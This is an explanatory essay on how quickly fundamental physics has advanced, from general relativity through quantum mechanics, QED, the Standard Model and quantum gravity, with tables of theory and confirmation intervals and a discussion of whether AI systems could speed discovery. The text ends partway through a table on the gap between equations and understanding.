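# How fast fundamental physics has advanced, and whether AI could speed it up

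## What counts as fundamental physics and how its pace can be measured

Fundamental physics is the search for the basic laws of matter, forces, space and time. Most physicists instead apply known laws to stars, crystals, plasmas and devices. The established core of fundamental physics is small, consisting of quantum mechanics, general relativity and the Standard Model of particle physics. The largest open problem is to find a quantum theory of gravity.

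How fast fundamental physics has advanced, and whether artificial intelligence (AI) could speed it up, depends on what counts as progress. Writing down a theory, confirming it by experiment and understanding it are separate achievements that can come decades apart.

### The main theories

Quantum mechanics describes matter and light at the scale of atoms and below. It represents a system's state as a wave function, and the Schrödinger equation describes how that function changes over time. Physicists use the wave function to calculate the probability of each possible result of a measurement, whereas older physics would have predicted one result with certainty. The theory explains chemical bonds and why atoms emit light only at particular colours. Physicists still disagree about what the wave function represents.

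General relativity is Albert Einstein's 1915 theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time. Mass and energy bend spacetime, and freely falling bodies follow the straightest possible paths through it. Newton's law of gravity is a good approximation when gravity is weak and speeds are low. Black holes and gravitational waves (ripples in spacetime that accelerating masses give off) follow from Einstein's equations.

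The Standard Model is the quantum field theory of all known particles and every known force except gravity. It treats particles as excitations of fields that fill all of space. Quarks and leptons, such as the electron, make up matter. Other particles, such as the photon, carry the forces, and the Higgs field gives many particles their mass. The model's predictions have matched collider experiments very well, but it does not explain dark matter, and physicists have to measure about twenty of its numbers, including particle masses, because the theory does not predict them.

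A theory of quantum gravity would make general relativity and quantum mechanics consistent with each other, but nobody has yet established one. The usual method for turning a classical theory into a quantum one fails for gravity because, at very high energies, it produces infinities that physicists cannot remove in the ordinary way. String theory and loop quantum gravity are the best-known candidates. In some approaches, space and time emerge from something more basic, a possibility that De Haro and de Regt (2018) examine in *A Precipice Below Which Lies Absurdity?*. They note that experiments have not yet confirmed such theories, except in approximations where they reproduce known physics.

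### The stages of discovery

A discovery in fundamental physics typically goes through five stages. It starts with a puzzle, which may be an observation that existing theory fails to explain or a conflict between two accepted principles. Someone then writes down equations that answer the puzzle, and physicists work out their consequences. Experimental confirmation comes from testing some of those consequences. Eventually, physicists understand the theory well enough to say what it implies, and why, without doing the full calculation each time. The stages don't always follow this order. Work on quantum gravity, for example, has produced many consequences and arguably some understanding, with no experimental confirmation in sight.

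The theory stage runs from the recognition of a puzzle to the publication of equations that answer it. The publication is easy to date, but deciding when the puzzle was recognised takes judgement. For general relativity, the stage could begin when astronomers found that Newton's law did not quite fit Mercury's orbit, or about half a century later, when Einstein saw that Newton's gravity did not fit his earlier work on relativity. In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) favour something like the later start. They argue that Einstein began from abstract principles of symmetry, guessed a theory that satisfied them, and only then looked for evidence.

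The measured pace also depends on what kind of equation counts as the end point. Shalyt and colleagues sort the history of physics into three rough levels. Ancient astronomers predicted eclipses from cycles, without a mathematical law. Johannes Kepler found formulas that fitted the planets' motions but could not derive them from anything deeper. Isaac Newton supplied principles that explain Kepler's formulas, the tides and the fall of an apple. Timing progress to a formula like Kepler's measures something different from timing it to a theory like Newton's. The difference matters a good deal for AI because a program can produce the first without coming near the second.

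Even a correct set of equations may need more work before anyone can test it. De Haro and de Regt distinguish a bare theory, which is only a set of equations or laws and makes no predictions, from an interpreted theory, which also connects those equations or laws to things in the world.

Working out the consequences of physical laws has no natural end. The physicist Tess Smidt remarks that the great laws "describe everything, and therefore almost nothing in particular", and *Physics Is Different* (Smidt, 2026) explains that physicists have to build simplified models before they can calculate anything from a law. The Schrödinger equation, for example, in principle covers every system of electrons and nuclei, but hydrogen is the only atom for which physicists can solve it exactly. In particle physics, much of the work goes into calculating scattering amplitudes, which physicists use to compute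 how likely particles are to interact in a given way. Pace at this stage means something like the number and difficulty of problems solved per year, or the time a standard calculation takes.

The confirmation lag is the time between a theory's prediction and the experiment or observation that confirms it. It depends heavily on instruments and standards of proof. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and the LIGO observatory first detected them in 2015. LIGO used two detectors with arms four kilometres long, which can register changes in distance a thousand times smaller than a proton. Better theoretical work could not have closed most of the gap between prediction and detection. Particle physicists announce a discovery only at "5σ", meaning a signal so strong that random fluctuation would produce it less than once in a million tries. The rule is this strict because the Large Hadron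 Collider produces up to thirty million proton collisions a second, and with that many events weaker signals turn up by chance.

### What it means to understand a theory

Understanding is the hardest stage to assign a date to, and some philosophers have doubted that it is a stage of science at all. Carl Hempel, whose account of scientific explanation dominated the mid-twentieth century, regarded the feeling of understanding as a psychological by-product. The best-known attempt to make the notion testable is the philosopher Henk de Regt's, which he first set out with Dennis Dieks in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2003). They proposed a general criterion for when a theory is intelligible, and allowed that the theories that meet it can change over time.

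*Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) restates the current form of the intelligibility test, under which a theory T is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can "recognize qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact calculations". Werner Heisenberg used nearly the same test in 1927. According to *Understanding and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2024), he held that physicists understand a theory when they can think through its experimental consequences qualitatively in all simple cases and have checked that applying it never leads to contradictions.

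De Regt illustrates the criterion with a heated gas, an example that *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (Kitajima 2025) also uses. The example assumes that the gas consists of many tiny particles flying about in a sealed, rigid container. Temperature reflects how fast the particles move, and pressure is the combined push of their impacts on the walls. Heating the gas speeds up the particles, so each one hits the walls harder and, because it crosses the container sooner, more often. We can conclude without any calculation that the pressure must rise.

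The same picture hints at the exact law. The force of each impact and the frequency of impacts are both proportional to speed, so pressure grows with the square of the speed. Temperature does too, so pressure should rise in proportion to temperature, as it does in an ideal gas. The picture also applies to new cases. If the walls can move, the gas will push them outwards until the pressure inside again matches the pressure outside. This is why, as the University of Calgary's *Pressure and Temperature* points out, the contents of a hot-air balloon expand when heated.

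Someone who had only a table of temperatures and pressures, even a perfectly accurate one, would be stuck when the container's walls began to move. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) imagine a more extreme case, an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle physics experiment. They write that it would transform science, but scientists would still want to know how the predictions came about.

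De Regt separates understanding a theory from understanding a phenomenon. To understand a phenomenon, scientists need an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, agrees with observation and does not contradict itself. A theory can therefore be intelligible but false or untested. Theories of quantum gravity are untested, so De Haro and de Regt mainly consider whether physicists can make them intelligible.

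The criterion has limits that matter for measuring pace. De Regt and colleagues describe it as a sufficient test, so a theory that fails it might be intelligible in some other way. Whether a theory passes also depends on the skills of the people using it. Heisenberg's 1925 version of quantum mechanics used arrays of numbers called matrices and offered no picture of the atom. It pleased the circle around Niels Bohr in Copenhagen, but most other physicists made little use of it until Erwin Schrödinger's wave equation gave them mathematics they could handle. So there is no single year in which physicists came to understand quantum mechanics, because the date depends on which physicists and which problems one considers.

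*Understanding Scientific Understanding*, a review of de Regt's 2017 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that a just-so story, invented after the fact to fit the data, seems able to meet all his conditions for understanding. That is a good reason never to treat understanding as a substitute for confirmation. De Regt stresses skill, while the philosopher Kareem Khalifa has defined understanding as knowledge of explanations. The difference may be smaller than it looks, since Kitajima reports that Khalifa has since accepted that such knowledge requires explanatory abilities. De Regt's emphasis on skill is more useful for questions of pace, because skill shows in what people can do.

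### The AI systems

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that developers first train on an enormous body of writing to predict the next word or fragment of a word. They then usually train it further to follow instructions and to reason through a problem before answering. An AI agent is an LLM connected to tools such as web search and code execution. The model proposes an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats, often for many steps with no person involved.

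Symbolic regression is an older and narrower technique, a computer search for a formula that fits data. Given the planets' distances from the Sun and the lengths of their years, such a program tries sums, products, powers and roots until some combination fits. With luck, it finds Kepler's law that the square of the year is proportional to the cube of the distance. *AI Feynman* (2019) describes a program tested on formulas from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. From a hundred data points, it recovered the formula for the energy of a moving mass, E = mc²/√(1 − v²/c²). It first used physical units to narrow the search, then tried candidate formulas by brute force. Without the units it failed, as did an earlier program called Eureqa. The result is impressive as search, but somebody had already picked out energy, mass, speed and the speed of light as the relevant quantities, and that choice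 was a large part of the original discovery.

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems on which researchers score AI systems, usually against known answers. UGPhysics, for example, contains 11,040 undergraduate problems in 13 subjects. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) reports that o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 49.8% on it. That score is almost no evidence of how well the systems of late 2026 perform, so scores in this area need to be reported with a date and the model's name.

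A single score also doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tested three models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) in worlds with altered laws, including one in which force equals mass times velocity. The models had to infer a pattern, formulate a law, predict from it and review the result. Their grasp of which way an effect goes did not reliably match their ability to compute its size, and computation was the bottleneck in the hardest world. De Regt's criterion treats qualitative insight without calculation as the sign of understanding, so, read literally, it might credit a model that gets the direction right and the number wrong. But de Regt meant it as a test of whether scientists have the skill to build explanatory models, and it is an open question whether a right qualitative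 answer indicates the same skill in an LLM.

### Which stages are slow, and which can AI reach?

How much AI could speed up fundamental physics depends on which of the five stages have taken the most time and on whether AI can do useful work at those stages. For example, an AI system that wrote down correct equations in an afternoon would change a great deal if physicists had lacked good equations, but little if the experiment to test them took fifty years to build.

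AI already helps with several stages of research. Symbolic regression produces equations like Kepler's, and LLMs help work out the consequences of theories. Smidt describes neural networks that detect gravitational-wave signals in LIGO's noisy data within seconds of their arrival. This speeds up data analysis but not detector construction. She also reports that an AI search found dozens of new detector layouts with better predicted sensitivity than current next-generation designs, though cost and engineering are obstacles to building them.

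According to Shalyt and colleagues, no AI system has made a discovery that rests on a new principle or a new mathematical framework. General relativity meets this bar, but they place the Standard Model one level down, among new equations and laws. An AI system could therefore, in principle, discover a theory comparable to the Standard Model without meeting the bar. The AI results they list at that lower level, such as a formula for the concentration of dark matter, are far more modest than the Standard Model.

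They also consider the suspicion that the obstacle is physics, not AI, because the remaining laws may be too complicated to find or too remote from experiment to test. They propose testing this by giving AI systems artificial worlds with hidden laws, or the evidence physicists had before a known discovery. If the systems succeeded at these tasks but produced nothing comparable about the real world, that would be some evidence that nature, or the lack of experiments, is limiting progress.

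Several kinds of evidence bear on the two parts of the question, and they can settle different things.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Historical chronologies | How long each stage took for theories that succeeded | Few cases, and start dates depend on judgement |
| Surveys and statistics | What physicists think of the field's progress, and how measurable output has changed | Papers, citations and prizes are rough stand-ins for discoveries |
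| Arguments about bottlenecks | How much time faster work at one stage could save overall | The answer depends on assumptions about the other stages |
| Rediscovery tests | Whether an AI system can find a known law from only what people knew beforehand | Data leakage: the answer may lurk in the training data or the prompt |
| Benchmarks | How systems compare on the same problems at a given date | Someone else has already chosen the question |
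| Reports of AI-assisted research | That a named system contributed to a particular new result | Successes get published more readily than failures, and the human share is hard to reconstruct |
| Observations of the field | How physicists' habits and grasp of their own work are changing | Often anecdotal |
| Forecasts | What informed people expected, and why | They are evidence about opinion first and about the future second |

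## How long the main theories took, from puzzle to confirmation

Counting from a reasonable start date, physicists took between eight and twenty-five years to write down each of the main theories of the twentieth century. Confirmation came anywhere from immediately to ninety-nine years later. Physicists have worked on quantum gravity for about a century and have not confirmed any theory of it.

A theory stage can be slow because physicists lack a crucial observation, the necessary mathematics, or the right idea. In the histories below, the mathematics nearly always existed already, and much of the delay came from mistaken beliefs held by good physicists.

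### General relativity, 1907–1915

In Newton's theory gravity acts instantly, which conflicts with Einstein's special theory of relativity (1905), in which nothing travels faster than light. Einstein took up the problem in 1907 while writing a review article. He first tried to find a law of gravity that obeys special relativity. *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics* (Norton 2020) explains that he gave this up because, in the versions he tried, a body moving sideways fell at a different rate from one without that motion, which contradicted the old observation that all bodies fall at the same rate.

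Einstein started from the observation that everything falls alike under gravity. Everything also appears to fall alike inside a steadily accelerating box. His equivalence principle was the assumption that uniform acceleration and a uniform gravitational field are physically the same in every respect. Special relativity can handle acceleration, so the principle gave him one gravitational field whose properties he could work out and then try to generalise.

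Einstein published nothing more on gravity until 1911, mainly because he was working on quantum puzzles, according to Straumann's *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity* (2011). Then he realised that astronomers might be able to see starlight bend near the Sun. By 1912 he had a theory of static gravitational fields, in which a speed of light that varied from place to place replaced Newton's gravitational potential. The first version violated conservation of momentum. Correcting this left the equivalence principle true only in infinitely small regions, a limit Einstein accepted reluctantly.

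When Einstein moved to Zürich in August 1912, he was convinced that the metric, written g_μν, should replace Newton's potential. The metric is a set of ten quantities at each point of spacetime that fix distances and durations. He still lacked field equations, which say how matter determines the metric. His friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, searched the literature and found that Bernhard Riemann and others had already developed the necessary geometry, which Einstein then had to learn.

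His research notebook from that winter contains this candidate:

R_μν = κT_μν

Here R_μν, the Ricci tensor, measures curvature, T_μν describes the energy and momentum of matter, and κ is a constant proportional to Newton's. The trouble was that, together with energy conservation and his choice of coordinates, the equation forced matter to have the same density everywhere. It could not even describe a star surrounded by empty space. Einstein found a way out for weak gravity:

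□(h_μν − ½η_μν h) = −2κT_μν

In this equation η_μν is the metric of flat spacetime, h_μν is the small departure from it, h is the "trace" of h_μν (a sum formed from its components), and □ is the operator that appears in wave equations. Straumann points out that this is the same equation the finished theory gives for weak fields. Einstein had it in 1912 but rejected it because he was sure that a weak static field changes only the time part of the metric and leaves space flat, whereas in this equation space was curved too. It took him three years to see that this curvature was not a problem, because it has no effect on slow bodies at the level of accuracy where Newton's law applies.

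The notebook contains a second near miss. On one page, Einstein wrote "probable gravitation tensor" beside the expression he would publish on 4 November 1915, but he then rejected it. Janssen and Renn (2015), in *Arch and scaffold*, trace the rejection to the way he used coordinates. He thought a single restriction on coordinates had to work for every problem, whereas physicists now choose whatever coordinates suit the problem. The restriction that recovered Newton's law failed in a rotating frame.

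Einstein and Grossmann instead built equations to meet the physical requirements directly, and published them in June 1913 as the *Entwurf* ("outline") theory. It has almost all the machinery of general relativity but the wrong field equations. Those equations hold only in a limited class of coordinates, a restriction Einstein called the "ugly dark spot" of the theory.

In August 1913 Einstein found an argument that seemed to make the dark spot unavoidable. If the field equations hold in all coordinates, one can take any solution, smoothly shift the metric inside a region of spacetime without matter (a "hole"), leave everything outside unchanged, and get another solution. The matter then does not fix the gravitational field in the hole. Einstein took this for a failure of determinism, but the two solutions describe the same physical situation. In January 1916 he told his friend Michele Besso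 that the argument had been right up to its final conclusion.

Astronomers had known since 1859 that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun drifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, by 43 seconds of arc per century. Einstein kept the *Entwurf* theory even after he and Besso calculated that it accounted for only about 18 seconds of this extra drift, or 5/12 of what general relativity later gave.

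It fell apart in the autumn of 1915. In September he found that a rotating frame did not satisfy its equations, and in October that his proof of their uniqueness was fallacious. He then submitted papers to the Prussian Academy on four successive Thursdays:

- On 4 November he returned to the equations from the notebook, which hold in a broad class of coordinates.
- On 11 November he extended them to all coordinates, at the price of assuming that all matter is electromagnetic.
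- On 18 November he derived Mercury's missing 43 seconds.
- On 25 November he dropped the assumption about matter and added a trace term, which gave the final equations, R_μν − ½g_μν R = κT_μν.

Einstein managed the Mercury calculation within days because he already had the method from his work with Besso. *Einstein's Working Sheets and His Search For a Unified Field Theory* (2019) recounts how historians discovered this by reconstructing his earlier notes.

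Einstein later claimed that mathematical elegance had led him to the equations. Smolin (2015), in *Lessons from Einstein’s 1915 discovery of general relativity*, calls this a myth and credits physical insight. Janssen and Renn mostly agree. They say Einstein kept the structure of the *Entwurf* theory and changed its definition of the gravitational field, a change he described to the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld as the key to the solution. But he also told Sommerfeld that only Riemann's mathematics could have provided a satisfactory theory. Janssen and Renn concede that the documents do not show whether the physics or the mathematics came first, and they argue that he needed both.

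The mathematician David Hilbert took up the problem after Einstein lectured on the *Entwurf* theory in Göttingen in the summer of 1915. On 20 November, five days before Einstein, he presented field equations of his own. In the 1990s, historians noticed page proofs of Hilbert's paper with a printer's stamp of 6 December. The proofs do not contain the explicit field equations, so Einstein cannot have taken his last step from them, as Sauer (1998) concludes in *The Relativity of Discovery*. Hilbert had chosen the right starting expression, from which the equations follow, but he had also accepted the hole argument and restricted the coordinates. He dropped the restriction in the version he published in March 1916. Einstein's paper had been in print since 2 December, according to *From the Berlin "Entwurf" Field Equations to the Einstein Tensor II* (2012), and Hilbert acknowledged Einstein's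 priority by hand on the proofs.

So Hilbert did not discover general relativity independently. His work shows how far an outstanding mathematician could get in under five months once someone else had supplied the physical ideas.

The slow step in general relativity was conceptual. Norton stresses that its discovery, unlike most in physics, did not depend on new data, and Straumann estimates that Einstein's errors delayed the theory by almost three years. Better data might still have helped. Einstein's 1911 prediction for the bending of starlight was half the correct value because it left out the curvature of space. He urged astronomers to measure the effect at the eclipse of 1914, but the outbreak of war stopped the German expedition. A good measurement would have contradicted his belief in flat space and might have ended the *Entwurf* theory a year earlier. British astronomers made the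 measurement in 1919 and found the full bending that the 1915 theory predicts.

### Quantum mechanics, 1900–1927

The physicists who developed quantum mechanics had plenty of data. In 1900 Max Planck matched the measured spectrum of heat radiation by assuming that matter exchanges energy only in packets proportional to frequency. Five years later Einstein proposed that light itself comes in such packets, an idea that Norton describes as already "encoded" in the measurements. In 1913 Niels Bohr explained the colours of light that hydrogen emits by assuming that its electron could occupy only certain orbits. Bohr's rules had no deeper justification, and they failed for helium, the next simplest atom.

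Physicists spent the next twelve years patching them. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg gave up on orbits and worked only with quantities that experimenters could observe, such as the frequencies and intensities of emitted light. Erwin Schrödinger published his wave equation in early 1926, building on Louis de Broglie's 1924 proposal that electrons behave like waves, and soon showed that his theory and Heisenberg's were equivalent. Max Born interpreted the theory in terms of probabilities that summer, and Heisenberg published the uncertainty principle in 1927.

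The mathematics used in quantum mechanics, matrices and wave equations, already existed in the nineteenth century. Physicists also had to be willing to stop asking where the electron is between measurements, and it is hard to see how anyone could have planned that change. They confirmed the theory almost immediately because the hydrogen spectrum had already been measured. New evidence followed in 1927, when experimenters saw electrons diffract from crystals as waves do.

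### Quantum electrodynamics, 1927–1949

Quantum electrodynamics (QED) applies quantum mechanics to light and electric charge. Paul Dirac made the first working version in 1927. Its first approximation gave good answers, but the next gave infinite ones. By 1930 Robert Oppenheimer had found that the theory predicted an infinite shift in an electron's energy levels from the electron's interaction with its own field. Many physicists concluded that the theory needed replacing.

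Renormalisation solved the problem of the infinities. The mass and charge that experimenters measure already include the effects of the electron's own field, so theorists can absorb the infinities into those two numbers, and everything else they calculate is then finite. Hendrik Kramers had the core of this idea in the late 1930s. Sidney Dancoff's 1939 calculation could have shown the infinities cancelling, but he left out some terms and concluded that they did not. The war then took most of these physicists away from the problem.

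In 1947 Willis Lamb and Robert Retherford measured a tiny gap between two energy levels of hydrogen that should be equal according to Dirac's theory of the electron. They used microwave techniques that had matured in wartime radar work. Hans Bethe roughly calculated the gap within weeks. By 1949 Sin-Itiro Tomonaga, Julian Schwinger and Richard Feynman had each produced a full method for such calculations, and Freeman Dyson had shown that the methods agree. The long delay occurred because the measurement was missing and because nobody developed an idea far enough until there was a number to explain.

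### The Standard Model, 1954–1973

The Standard Model is the best case for studying delay because Weinberg, one of its makers, gave a frank account of his own mistakes in a 2003 talk, *The Making of the Standard Model*. He describes the 1950s as a time of frustration. The theory of the weak force, which causes radioactive beta decay, produced infinities that renormalisation could not remove. Theories of the strong force, which binds the atomic nucleus, were useless in practice because the usual approximations work only when a force is weak.

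In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills generalised electromagnetism to a larger family of theories in which a symmetry determines the form of the force. The symmetry also requires the particles that carry the force to be massless, and physicists supposed that they would already have noticed such particles if they existed. A series of wrong experimental results also misled physicists about the basic form of the weak force until 1957–58, so nobody could see how well a Yang–Mills theory might suit it.

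Physicists solved the mass problem with spontaneous symmetry breaking, in which the equations have a symmetry that empty space does not share. In 1961 Jeffrey Goldstone announced a theorem that seemed to rule this out by requiring additional massless particles. In 1964 Peter Higgs, and independently François Englert and Robert Brout, found that the theorem does not apply to Yang–Mills theories, in which the unwanted particles disappear and the force carriers gain mass.

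Three more years passed before anyone applied this idea to the right forces. Weinberg had been trying to build a theory of the strong force, but it kept predicting zero mass for a particle known to have mass. In 1967 he realized that the theory would work for the weak force and electromagnetism together, with the photon as the massless particle. Abdus Salam reached the same electroweak theory independently.

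Both men guessed that the theory was renormalisable, but neither proved it. Weinberg explains that the proof needed path integrals, which sum over every possible history of a system, and that he disliked them. He tried an older method without success, then gave the problem to a student, who also failed. Gerard 't Hooft, a student of Martinus Veltman in Utrecht, made the breakthrough with path integrals in 1971. Feynman had developed path integrals in the 1940s, so Weinberg's dislike of them was partly responsible for the delay.

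Until then, hardly anyone had paid attention to the electroweak theory, which *The Rise of Particle Physics* (2025) attributes to the missing proof. For much the same reason, sources disagree about when the Standard Model began. *Conference Summary and Outlook* (2018) gives the usual starting point, Weinberg's 1967 paper. *The Rise of Particle Physics* argues for 't Hooft's result, and *Field Theory and Standard Model* dates the model's completion to 1973.

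Physicists arrived at the modern theory of the strong force, quantum chromodynamics (QCD), in 1973. In 1968 experimenters at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center (SLAC) had fired electrons at protons and found small constituents inside that moved almost freely. This puzzled physicists because the theories they knew gave forces that grow stronger at short distances. They thought they had good evidence that every renormalisable theory behaves this way, and *Perturbation Theory* (2007) notes that this belief slowed progress. In 1973 David Gross and Frank Wilczek, and independently David Politzer, showed that Yang–Mills forces can weaken at short distances, a property called asymptotic freedom. 't Hooft had announced the result at a conference in 1972 but had not published it. Asymptotic freedom, together with the earlier idea that protons consist of quarks, gave physicists QCD.

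Confirming the electroweak theory was messier than textbooks suggest. The theory predicts "neutral currents", in which a neutrino bounces off another particle and neither changes its electric charge. In 1972 Weinberg calculated that for protons this should happen between 0.15 and 0.25 times as often as a related reaction that experimenters knew well. A 1970 experiment had measured 0.12 ± 0.06, but the team did not believe it was seeing neutral currents and reported the figure as an upper limit. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, announced the discovery of neutral currents in 1973. Two experiments on bismuth atoms seemed to contradict the theory in 1976, but a SLAC measurement settled the question in the theory's favour in 1978. CERN found the W and Z particles, which carry the weak force, in 1983.

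### Quantum gravity, about 1916 to the present

Einstein remarked in 1916 that quantum effects must modify general relativity, and Oskar Klein suggested in 1927 that they would change the concepts of space and time, as Carlo Rovelli recounts in *Notes for a brief history of quantum gravity*. Léon Rosenfeld made the first technical attempt at a quantum theory of gravity in 1930. In 1936 Matvei Bronstein recovered Newton's law from the exchange of a single graviton, the hypothetical quantum of gravity. *The Quantum Theory Of Gravitation, Effective Field Theories, and Strings* (2024) includes this step in its chronology. In 1938 Heisenberg pointed out that a feature of gravity's coupling constant was likely to cause trouble, and that feature produces the infinities that still block the ordinary approach.

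Attempts to reconcile quantum theory with gravity began in 1916 or 1930, depending on what counts as an attempt. *On first attempts to reconcile quantum principles with gravity* (2013) argues for including every effort to reconcile the two, even those that do not quantise gravity itself. String theory began in the late 1960s as a theory of the strong force, and physicists proposed it as a theory of gravity in 1974. Weinberg said in 2003 that he wanted to encourage string theorists, because the good ideas of the 1950s and 1960s had also taken a long time to mature. Twenty-three years later, string theory still has no experimental confirmation.

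Data on quantum gravity are certainly missing, because physicists expect its effects to become strong at energies about a million billion times those of the Large Hadron Collider. Physicists may also be missing an idea, or holding a false belief like the one that delayed Einstein by three years. Nobody can tell while the problem is unsolved, since historians identified the slow steps in the other theories only after seeing the answer.

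### The intervals

| Theory | Start date used | Equations | Theory stage | Another defensible start | Slow step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General relativity | 1907, equivalence principle | 1915 | 8 years | 1859, Mercury's orbit: 56 years | False beliefs about coordinates and flat space |
| Quantum mechanics | 1900, Planck's packets | 1925–26 | 25 years | 1913, Bohr's atom: 12 years | Missing idea: giving up orbits |
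| QED | 1927, Dirac's theory | 1949 | 22 years | 1947, Lamb's measurement: 2 years | Missing data and a neglected idea |
| Electroweak theory | 1954, Yang–Mills | 1967 (renormalisability 1971) | 13 years (17) | 1934, first theory of the weak force: 33 years | Missing idea, after misleading data |
| QCD | 1964, quarks | 1973 | 9 years | 1968, SLAC experiment: 5 years | False belief about forces at short distances |
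| Quantum gravity | 1930, Rosenfeld | None established | 96 years so far | 1916, Einstein's remark: 110 years | Unknown, but data are missing |

Confirmation lags follow a different pattern.

| Prediction | Predicted | Confirmed | Lag | What physicists were waiting for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury's extra drift | 1915 | Already observed in 1859 | None | Nothing |
| Bending of starlight | 1915 | 1919 | 4 years | An eclipse, and the end of the war |
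| Electron waves | 1924 | 1927 | 3 years | Clean scattering from crystals |
| Neutral currents | 1967 | 1973 | 6 years | A reason to look, and a large detector |
| W and Z particles | 1967 | 1983 | 16 years | A powerful enough collider |
| Neutrino | 1930 | 1956 | 26 years | Nuclear reactors |
| Higgs boson | 1964 | 2012 | 48 years | A more powerful collider |
| Gravitational waves | 1916 | 2015 | 99 years | Extremely sensitive detectors |

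Nearly all the longest delays came from waiting for suitable equipment. Wolfgang Pauli proposed the neutrino in 1930 to explain energy that seemed to vanish in beta decay. By 1934 theorists had calculated that it would pass through matter so easily that detecting it looked hopeless. Frederick Reines and Clyde Cowan detected it in 1956 because a nuclear reactor gave them an enormous supply of neutrinos.

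Even these figures depend on what counts as the prediction and what counts as confirmation. The Higgs lag falls to 45 years if one starts from Weinberg's 1967 paper, which predicted the particle's interactions but not its mass. Weinberg regarded that paper as the first appearance of the particle in its modern form. The lag for gravitational waves falls to about 63 years if one accepts the indirect evidence of 1978–79, when astronomers showed that a pair of orbiting stars was losing energy at the rate Einstein's theory predicts.

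### How much sooner could the theories have come?

Several people often make the same discovery independently. According to John Hedley Brooke, the sociologist Robert Merton held that this is the norm, and that a discovery seems solitary when one person publishes before the others can make it. If so, removing any one physicist from history would change little. The claim is hard to test, because once a discovery is published, nobody else can make it independently. A commenter in a LessWrong forum discussion, *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, observes that we can be confident a discovery was solitary only if everyone else ignored it for a long time.

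The history of physics mostly supports Merton. Heisenberg and Schrödinger reached quantum mechanics by different routes within a year of each other. Tomonaga, Schwinger and Feynman all solved QED, Tomonaga while cut off in Japan by the war. Sheldon Glashow in 1961, Salam and John Ward in 1964, and Weinberg in 1967 all arrived at the symmetry group of the electroweak theory. Weinberg's explanation is that the particles they were considering could have led anyone only to that group. Special relativity also fits the pattern, since Einstein himself called it "ripe for discovery in 1905".

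It is hard to estimate how long general relativity would have taken without Einstein. The Conversation's *Without Einstein it would have taken decades longer to understand gravity* suggests that physicists might have had to wait until 1979, when astronomers found a quasar that appears twice in the sky because a galaxy bends its light. Newtonian gravity can also bend light, by half as much, so astronomers could have explained the double image with a heavier galaxy, contrary to the article's claim that only curved spacetime could have made sense of it. The physicist Sean Carroll, in *Why general relativity would’ve been discovered without Einstein*, takes the opposite view and describes Einstein as part of a long conversation among scientists.

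Carroll is probably right about the outcome, though the delay could still have been long. The nearest rival, Gunnar Nordström, had a relativistic theory of gravity by 1913, but it got the direction of Mercury's extra drift wrong and predicted no bending of starlight by the Sun. By the 1960s particle theorists had derived Einstein's equations in a different way, starting from gravitons. So without Einstein, a delay of a few decades seems plausible, and one of seventy years less so.

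How much sooner a theory could have come depends on when its last necessary ingredient became available. For general relativity that was the autumn of 1912, so the theory could have come three years sooner. The electroweak theory could have appeared in 1964, also three years sooner than it did. QED might have come most of a decade sooner if Dancoff's calculation had been correct. Physicists already had everything they needed for de Broglie's electron waves in 1905, so quantum mechanics could in principle have come many years sooner.

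Hindsight can make these delays look too long, however. For asymptotic freedom, discovered in 1973, five years is a fairer figure than the nineteen since Yang–Mills theory was published in 1954. Physicists worked out how to turn such theories into proper quantum theories only in the 1960s, and they had little reason to look for a force that weakens at short distances until the SLAC experiment of 1968. Similarly, few people would have known what to do with de Broglie's idea of a wave attached to an electron before Bohr's model of the atom had succeeded and then run into problems it couldn't solve.

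Small time savings could add up if important discoveries have to come in sequence, as another commenter in the LessWrong discussion imagines. Making one discovery a year early would then bring all the later ones forward by a year. The table of confirmation lags suggests that this doesn't hold when confirmation has to wait for other technology. If Einstein had finished general relativity in 1912, physicists would still have needed lasers before they could build a detector like LIGO.

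### Limits of the record

Half a dozen cases are too few for a reliable average, and these are not independent. The same wars interrupted several of them, and the same people recur. Einstein appears in three of the six theories in the first table, and QED supplied both the methods and the standards for the Standard Model.

Selection bias is a worse problem. Apart from quantum gravity, every theory in the table succeeded. Einstein spent roughly his last thirty years looking for a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism, without success. In the 1960s many theorists hoped to explain the strong force without quantum fields, and their programme faded. If the tables included such efforts, the typical interval between recognising a puzzle and solving it would be much longer, and in some cases it would have no end. The confirmation lags have the same bias, because a prediction enters the table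 only when somebody confirms it, so a table drawn up in 2011 would have left out the Higgs boson.

How long a theory took also depends on the start date chosen. General relativity took eight or fifty-six years, and QED took two or twenty-two. The shorter figures measure how long physicists needed once they had the right clue, while the longer ones include the time when nobody knew which clue mattered. Physicists had known for nearly three hundred years that all bodies fall at the same rate, but almost nobody before 1907 thought this was a puzzle.

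## How long it took to understand the theories once they were written down

Physicists have often worked with correct equations for decades before they understood what the equations implied. In the cases below, understanding in de Regt's sense (seeing what a theory implies without doing the full calculation) came one to forty-four years after the equations, except in one case where it came first. The meaning of quantum mechanics is still disputed after ninety-nine years.

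| Case | Equations | Understanding | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special relativity | 1904, Lorentz | 1905, Einstein | 1 year |
| Equivalence principle | 1915, Einstein's field equations | 1907, Einstein | Minus 8 years |
| Black hole horizon | 1916, Schwarzschild | 1958–60, Finkelstein, Kruskal and Szekeres | 42–44 years |
| Energy in gravitational waves | 1916, Einstein | 1957, Chapel Hill meeting | 41 years |
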